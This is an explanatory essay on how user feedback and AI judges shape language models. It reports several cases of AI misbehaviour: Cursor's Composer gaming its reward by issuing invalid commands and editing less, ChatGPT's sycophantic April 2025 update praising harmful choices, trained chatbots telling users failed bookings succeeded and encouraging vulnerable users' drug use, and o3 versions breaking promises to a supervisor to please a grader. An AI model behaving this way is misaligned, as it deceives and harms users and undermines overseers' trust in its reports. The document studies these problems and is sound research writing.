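Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argued that user feedback has a poor reputation because of how it is evaluated. To test this on answers with known errors, they took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model insert four kinds of error, one at a time. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account.

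Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. Both revisions started from the same faulty answer, so the comparison avoids the problem in the earlier study. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error. Separately, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint, as an ordinary judge would.

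The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints. They left out complaints about personal preference, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Planted errors fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Judge preferred the only version that fixed the planted error | 54.6% | 80.8% |
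| Real complaints resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaints resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the only version that resolved the real complaint | 34% | 54% |

Detailed feedback worked best. In a smaller test with planted errors, the small model fixed about 60% of them when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, and 66% when the feedback identified the problem. The 80.8% in the table is for feedback that explained the fix, much like a suggested edit.

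The results for real complaints are less certain. A person checked 63 of Gemini's judgments on whether a revision had resolved the complaint, and the two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. Across both models, with and without feedback, Gemini rated about 60% of the revisions of real answers as successful. If the person did too, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 64% of the time.

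This affects the 34% and 54% in particular, because they cover only cases where Gemini classified one version as resolving the complaint and the other as not resolving it. If that classification was wrong, the judge's preference for the other version may have been reasonable. The rise from 70% to 89% is also partly a result of the test's design, because the checker tested whether a revision made the change requested in the complaint, and only one of the two revisions had been written to make it.

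The planted errors are better evidence that the judge overlooks mistakes. In 205 of the large model's cases, only the version written with feedback fixed the error. The judge preferred the faulty version in 39% of these and rated another 6% as ties. Nobody checked its choices by hand, because annotators found the long answers too difficult to compare, but style is hard to accept as a reason for preferring an answer that would delete every account.

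The judge could recognise such errors when the answers were otherwise identical, choosing the original over a copy with one planted error at least 96% of the time. But revisions written without feedback contained more changes to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have favoured these changes even when the error remained.

Judges also did worse on errors that they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the correct version 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed the complaint. This also explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the errors of the small model, Qwen3-8B, and poorly on those of the large one, Gemini 3 Flash. Most of Qwen3-8B's errors were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3 Flash's were often hard for it too.

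### Learning from polite customers

All these experiments ended after one round of revision or training. Kongsilp instead let small language models learn from their own work every night, in 127 runs, or "lives", that lasted from two weeks to a year. In most runs, the model worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 purchases a day, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those.

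When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. In a version that also received the customer's comments, five runs continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5.

Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to score customers' reactions, without access to the purchase itself. This worked fairly well while the simulated customers were blunt, but he then made them behave more like people. One customer who had asked for loafers and got nothing replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The scoring model gave this reply the top score, so the shopping model was trained on an attempt in which it had bought nothing.

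Three of the five lives with this reader collapsed after the first night. In each, the model had learned from between one and three such give-ups. It then mostly stopped buying things, so nearly all its later attempts also failed. Early mistakes did the most damage because the model had few other lessons at that point. Across all versions of the reader, the model learned from a failure on the first night in seven shopping lives, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less.

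The remedy was to learn nothing from unclear reactions. A new version of the reader first checks whether the customer has clearly judged the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and "I guess that'll do" don't count. If the judgment is clear, the reader then classifies it as good or bad. Both steps require high confidence.

On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. A rough calculation shows why this matters. An untrained model buys nothing in about 24 of its first 30 attempts, and the simulated customer then gives up half the time, which makes 12 give-ups. At the old error rate, about two of them become lessons on the first night. At the new rate, this happens to only about one life in eight. (It happened to one of the five, which collapsed.)

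The other four lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of lives that learned from the true outcome. After 60 days, they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still good, and at most 10% were failures. But they got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the lives that knew the true outcome, because many satisfied customers never said anything clear enough to count.

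Scarcity may not be the whole explanation, since lives in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with no more than seven lessons in total. Repetition may also have contributed. Every night the model trained on its most recent 40 to 50 lessons, so at two lessons a day it kept repeating the same few weeks of purchases. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes a direct test, in which a model given the true outcome gets only two lessons a day.

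Abstaining couldn't help when the customer was sincerely mistaken. In the customer-service experiment in which 80% of the lessons were failures, one customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model failed to cancel them, but the customer couldn't see the booking database and thanked the model warmly. The reader correctly classified this as clear approval.

The larger of the two models in that experiment completed 23% of exam tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' thanks. Its score also fell, to 13%, in runs where it learned only from true successes, so bad lessons explain only part of the decline. Bad lessons made the biggest difference on airline tasks, where learning from customers' thanks lowered the score from 25% to 2%, while learning from true successes raised it from 28% to 35%.

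These models are tiny by current standards, and in the shop they mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. A chatbot that learns from a million reactions at a time wouldn't collapse because one customer responded politely to a failure. It would probably take many customers responding politely to the same kind of failure.

### Replacing the judge, or the user

An LLM judge costs far less than a human one and can read every conversation, so makers have good reason to use it instead of users' opinions. The results with planted errors suggest that this works best when the judge is much stronger than the model it judges. A maker testing its most capable model has no stronger judge available, so users' complaints about that model's errors are the hardest to replace.

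The judge's answer also depends on the question. When shown the complaint, Gemini 3.1 Pro could confirm that a version had fixed the error, but then choose the unfixed version when asked which was better overall. A maker can therefore turn each accepted complaint into a test and run it on every new version. For the lift notice, the maker would ask the judge whether the English states that the lift is out of service until Friday. For the cancelled flights, a program should check the database instead.

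Developers also use language models to simulate users. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with real ones in 1,000 conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 418 for GPT-4o-mini and 2,102 for GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona. GPT-4o-mini also made far fewer language errors than real users. The simulated users also volunteered more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback, so a chatbot tested on them would probably look better than it is. A model trained on real users' messages came closer to the real mix of feedback, although its training data overlapped with the conversations in the test.

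More realistic wording would solve only part of the problem. Kongsilp's simulated customers gave up politely after half of the failed purchases because he set that rate. They always knew whether they had got the right product, and his airline customers never saw the database. Such an experiment can show what happens to a model if people behave in a certain way, but not how often they do or which errors they notice. A simulated tenant would discover the mistake in the lift notice only if the simulation included a broken lift.

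The company Cursor trains its programming assistant, Composer, partly on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." The company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

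Training on real reactions caused problems, as training on thumbs ratings can. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because users couldn't object to code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

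## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: good ratings for a faulty model

Cursor caught Composer's unwanted behavior because it tracked the assistant's edits. OpenAI had no comparable measure of flattery when it released its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and the users who tried the update before its release liked it.

### From release to withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. OpenAI gives these dates in the longer of its two accounts:

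- On Thursday 24 April, the company began to release the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend, staff monitored how people used it and what feedback they gave. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the problem.
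- On Monday 28 April, they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a journey of spiritual awakening. According to CNN (2025), it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT answered that this wasn't wrong, just "revealing". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes its response to a plan to sell excrement on a stick: "It's not just smart — it's genius."

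The messages about the toaster and the excrement were jokes, and the one about medication may have been a test, but someone who really had stopped taking their medication could have received the same reply. Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

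### Thumbs as one reward among several

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the thumbs ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

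An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the thumbs signal.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 10% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.725 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.675 | 0.72 |

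The honest answer receives a higher reward than the flattering one as long as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for less than a third of the total. Above that share, training makes flattery more likely. In laboratory experiments, training on user approval has even led models to manipulate users.

Changes that look harmless separately can also cause trouble together. Suppose the thumbs start at 10% and two changes each add 15 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI's update also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

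OpenAI therefore doesn't attribute the fault to the ratings alone. It had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a firmer conclusion. Staff found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. To separate the causes, the company would have to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and compare the results. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

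The new signal may not explain all of the flattery, because some of it was older than the April update. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Thumbs ratings may still have contributed to the earlier flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, describes them as part of how the company normally teaches its models to behave.

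### The testers who were overruled

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

These A/B tests measured which of two answers users chose, how they used the model, and their thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had already added to the training. Picking the most popular of several versions also favours whatever users overrate, as with the 26 candidate translations.

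Experienced staff also tried the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI writes that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, the company knew fairly precisely what was wrong before the release. In both accounts, the company released the model because users had reacted well to it.

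The decision wasn't obviously unreasonable, because the company was weighing a few testers' impressions against users' reactions and mostly good results from its automated tests. Expert testers can be wrong, just as professional translators miss errors, and the public rarely hears about an update that testers disliked but that turned out well. This one case can't show how often a maker should side with its testers.

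But the testers had spent a lot of time with the model, so they were more likely to notice that it praised everything. OpenAI could easily have checked their suspicion by asking HH to assess 50 good business plans and 50 terrible ones. If HH had praised 48 of the good ones and 45 of the terrible ones, the problem would have been obvious. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

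### Why the ratings were good

Someone who asks ChatGPT about her business plan sees only the answer to her own question. If it calls the plan brilliant, she may believe it and sincerely give it a thumbs-up. To judge that praise, she would need to know how often the chatbot also praises terrible plans. In the example above, it praises 96% of good plans and 90% of terrible ones, so its praise is almost no evidence that a plan is good. Collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal this, because each user would still be judging one pleasant answer.

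The people who made fun of the update tested it differently, by submitting ideas they knew were bad, such as a café serving soggy cereal, which ChatGPT said "has potential". They shared screenshots, so everyone could compare how ChatGPT replied to very different messages. Flattery is easy to recognise in ten replies about other people's bad ideas, though few people can recognise it from one reply about their own.

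The complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If only 1% of them had disliked the flattery, that would still have been five million people, enough for a loud public protest. Such a small group could easily go unnoticed in an A/B test that averages everyone's reactions. A majority may well have preferred the flattering version. The screenshots were convincing evidence because anyone could see that the answers were bad, however many people had liked them.

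Ratings given straight after an answer also miss effects that take time. OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The number of people who return each day covers a longer period, but it includes people as successes even when their use of ChatGPT is harmful. Some people whose false beliefs ChatGPT encouraged that spring and summer came back every day for many hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't be responsible for all of these cases.

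OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or distressed may have used the chatbot more. Either way, heavy use is a poor sign that a chatbot is good for people.

The most serious cases are also too rare to show up in a small test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test group of 10,000 would include only about seven such users, and if they liked what the chatbot told them, their ratings would count in its favour.

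### Meta's failed twelfth version

Meta had similar trouble with the model it designed to keep people chatting with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, describes 15 versions of the model. The main reward signal came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. Meta also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. It kept only the predictors of continuing and of thumbs-ups, because they were the most reliable.

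Even these had biases. Besides the tendency to give a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, the team found three other problems:

- Users often didn't rate a clarifying question but did rate the final answer. The thumbs predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions. (Cursor's assistant learned the opposite habit.)
- The balance of positive and negative reactions depended on what people were doing, such as romantic role-play or making images. A predictor could do well by recognising the activity, without judging the answer.
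- The predictors paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Before releasing a version, the team used models trained on annotators' choices to estimate how often its answers would be preferred to the previous version's, separately for conversations with real users and with internal testers. A week-long A/B test then measured how often people used the characters and, among those who did, how much they used them. The table shows the results for the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch.

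| Version | Estimated wins, users' conversations | Estimated wins, internal conversations | Change in how often people used it | Change in how much they used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | -0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | -2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
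| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest estimated win rate on users' conversations, but people used it slightly less than the previous version. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that its reward model scored too highly. It decided to keep the estimated win rate below 65% in future, and treated a large gap between the two estimates as a warning.

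The 65% limit doesn't fit the team's own figures very well, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and did well. The estimates on internal conversations look like a better guide. The three versions with the lowest estimates on those conversations, 8, 12 and 15, were also the three that didn't clearly increase how often people used the characters. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but the results support checking a model against conversations from more than one source.

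The predictors of users' reactions don't seem to have given any warning either, since their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. *CharacterFlywheel* cites the failure of version 12 as one reason for not using these predictors as a direct reward, but doesn't specify what part they played in training that version.

Meta used them to rank candidate answers instead. A model writes several answers to the same message, and the one with the highest combined score becomes a training example if that score is high enough. As with translation metrics, this is less risky than training on the scores directly. But later versions are trained on the chosen answers, so a slight preference for flattery could still build up over time.

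Meta's final test might not catch this, because flattery may be part of what keeps people chatting. The main characteristics the team tracked included unnecessary refusals, preachiness and emojis, but not flattery. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which the paper presents as an improvement.

Correcting the score may not be enough to stop an unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, so using them could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A chatbot might also copy flattery from its own earlier replies.

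### What OpenAI changed

After the April incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could then stop a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal.

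OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published in August 2025, describes a new reward signal that scored answers for sycophancy. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

That is a large improvement, and the A/B tests are the better evidence because they used real conversations. But if the company measured sycophancy with the same kind of scoring that it used in training, both results could miss forms of flattery that the scoring does not detect. Users' preferences also kept a role in GPT-5 by helping to train the router, the part of ChatGPT that decides which model should answer a question.

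Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The company was therefore trying to make ChatGPT both safer and more popular, but users' approval is a reliable guide only to its popularity.

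OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a safer use of feedback. The company collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and used these to test the new model. A language model with web access checked the new answers, so the test didn't depend on whether anyone liked them. This method works for errors that users notice, but it is less suited to catching flattery, because few people will report praise that they believe.

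The same document reports tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, but its safety results include no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may have run such a test without publishing the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced them because of that model's hacking abilities, so they don't show how the company now handles disagreements between testers and users over a chatbot's tone.

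New tests also can't cover every habit that training might produce. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no failing test or sudden jump in a training measure pointed to the cause. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company and some users noticed a bigger increase after GPT-5.4, and an investigation then linked the habit to an optional "nerdy" personality. A user who saw one goblin in an otherwise good answer had no reason to give the answer a thumbs-down.

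## Experiments in which models learn to win approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, so the incident can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Researchers have studied the effect of approval more directly by training models to earn it and comparing their behaviour before and after training.

### Why an unnoticed error earns a reward

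In an account of its early work on AI-written critiques, OpenAI warned that models trained on people's judgments may learn to produce answers that look good but contain "errors we systematically fail to notice". To see why, suppose the tenant rates three possible translations of the Leipzig lift notice, and each thumbs-up counts as a reward of 1.

| Translation | Correct? | Does she notice an error? | Reward |
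|---|---|---|---|
| "The lift is out of service until Friday." | Yes | There is none | 1 |
| "The lift is except operation to Friday." | No | Yes | 0 |
| "The lift will be out of service by Friday." | No | No | 1 |

Training on her ratings makes the garbled translation less likely, but it gives the model no reason to prefer "until" to "by".

If c is the share of answers that are correct, m is the share of wrong answers whose errors raters miss, and raters approve every answer in which they see no error, then

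approval rate = c + (1 − c) × m

With c = 50% and m = 40%, raters approve 70% of answers. Raising c by ten percentage points increases approval to 76%, and raising m by ten points instead increases it to 75%. Training can therefore improve a model's ratings by making its errors harder to notice, without anyone intending to deceive. This is most likely when the model has no easy way to give more correct answers.

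### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on the reactions of simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model and then learned from their ratings. There were four kinds of conversation:

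- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and wants encouragement.
- A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also encouraged drug use, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The booking example matches the last row of the table. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error and good ones when it claimed success, much as Kongsilp's airline customers did.

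In these runs, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. Users might plausibly reward an error that nobody can see, but many people who confess to a temptation would not thank a chatbot for encouraging it. The researchers therefore repeated these therapy-style conversations with a mixed group of users. Each conversation included background on the user. For 2% of users, it suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and for the rest, it suggested that they could make their own decisions. Only the 2% rewarded harmful encouragement.

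The trained model encouraged those users' harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background distinguished the two groups without calling anyone gullible.

An average rating can hide harmful replies to a small group of users. Suppose 80% of the independent users approve of the replies both before and after training, while approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 40% to 95%. Overall approval rises from 79.2% to 80.3%, which looks like a small improvement. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see only about two with vulnerable users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the clues that triggered its harmful replies.

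Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried worked best in every setting. With the judge in place, the booking assistant stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. A judge with access to the error message can easily identify a false confirmation, but it may miss a remark about the weather because it sounds like ordinary advice.

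The simulated users may be much easier to manipulate than real ones. The researchers concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, but reply that the result with 2% requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers, and that repeating the experiment on real people would be costly and possibly unethical. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, but the experiment can't show how many such people there are or how clearly their messages would identify them. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and all the models tested are now old.

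### Human raters who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually by way of a reward model.)

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

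These people judged the models only before and after training, while the reward during training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because in a pilot study the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

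Training hardly increased the share of correct answers, but the raters approved more of them.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' wrong decisions, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

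With the specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Less effort can't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters had only three minutes to read texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far too little time to read them carefully. More time would presumably have helped, although few chatbot users spend even three minutes checking an answer.

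In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They examined the code and found that the reading model was given only the beginning of each text during training, which in 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The reward model was not given the text at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

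In the formula, the model had almost no way to raise c, so it could mainly raise m. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests with human raters.

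In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the original researchers reply that cutting long texts is common in training. They say they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But their paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the training as standard practice.

The experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, because people accepted more of its wrong answers. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect when the model has the information it needs. The programming result is more reliable. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

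### Taking the grader's side

A model's good answers don't show why it gives them. It may be honest because its developers want honesty, or because honesty has earned high scores. The difference matters when the grader, the automatic process that scores answers in training, rewards something the developers don't want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. For each test, they made two copies of a version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other read the reverse.

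Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although using the tool was the way to complete its programming task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

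The late version broke its promise less often in the second column of figures than in the first, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often. Because the late version had already broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, the striking change is the drop to 9% when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

To check whether later versions simply absorb documents better, the researchers used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and also set other authorities against each other, including users and the leadership. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

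The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. Since the grader in the documents was automatic, the experiment doesn't show that thumbs ratings have the same effect. It does suggest that test results may be misleading, because a model that follows its grader will behave well in any test where it expects good behaviour to score well.

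Companies also train on many signals at once, whereas most of these experiments used one. Extra signals help if they catch different errors. If raters miss 40% of wrong answers and an automatic check also misses 40%, both miss only 16% when their mistakes are unrelated (0.4 × 0.4). If both tend to miss the same errors, that share can be as high as 40%. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less, so an accurate signal helps a lot. But ChatGPT's April 2025 update went wrong even though it combined several signals, and the booking assistant got around its judge.

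### Help from AI critics

Another approach is to reduce m by helping raters notice more errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out faults in programs written by ChatGPT. Paid reviewers planted subtle bugs in the programs and wrote descriptions of them. They then ranked several critiques of each program. Knowing about the bug made it much easier to tell whether a critique had identified it.

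CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

OpenAI also tried the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Comparing these figures overstates the benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique could also have led people to mark down good answers. Still, many of the answers marked down probably contained errors that training would otherwise have rewarded.

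The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Longer critiques reported more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic flags eight of them along with 18 sound programs. Only eight of its 26 warnings are right, and if raters believe them all, training will penalise 18 good programs. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some of the false alarms and found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. The researchers did not test whether training on the improved ratings produces a better model.

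Later experiments suggest that the form of AI help matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual statements from Google's Gemini with the help of an AI fact-checker. On 280 statements where the fact-checker had little confidence and was right only about 60% of the time, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the fact-checker's search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but misled people when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

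Even the quotations stopped helping once the raters had more practice. The raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of statements had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult statements.

Researching a wrong answer doesn't necessarily make people doubt it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and could research it online, and half also received research advice from GPT-4. The advice didn't help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

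With newer models, people still gain mostly by accepting correct suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence. Seeing its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Such help makes ratings more accurate on average, but it does little to correct errors the model misses.

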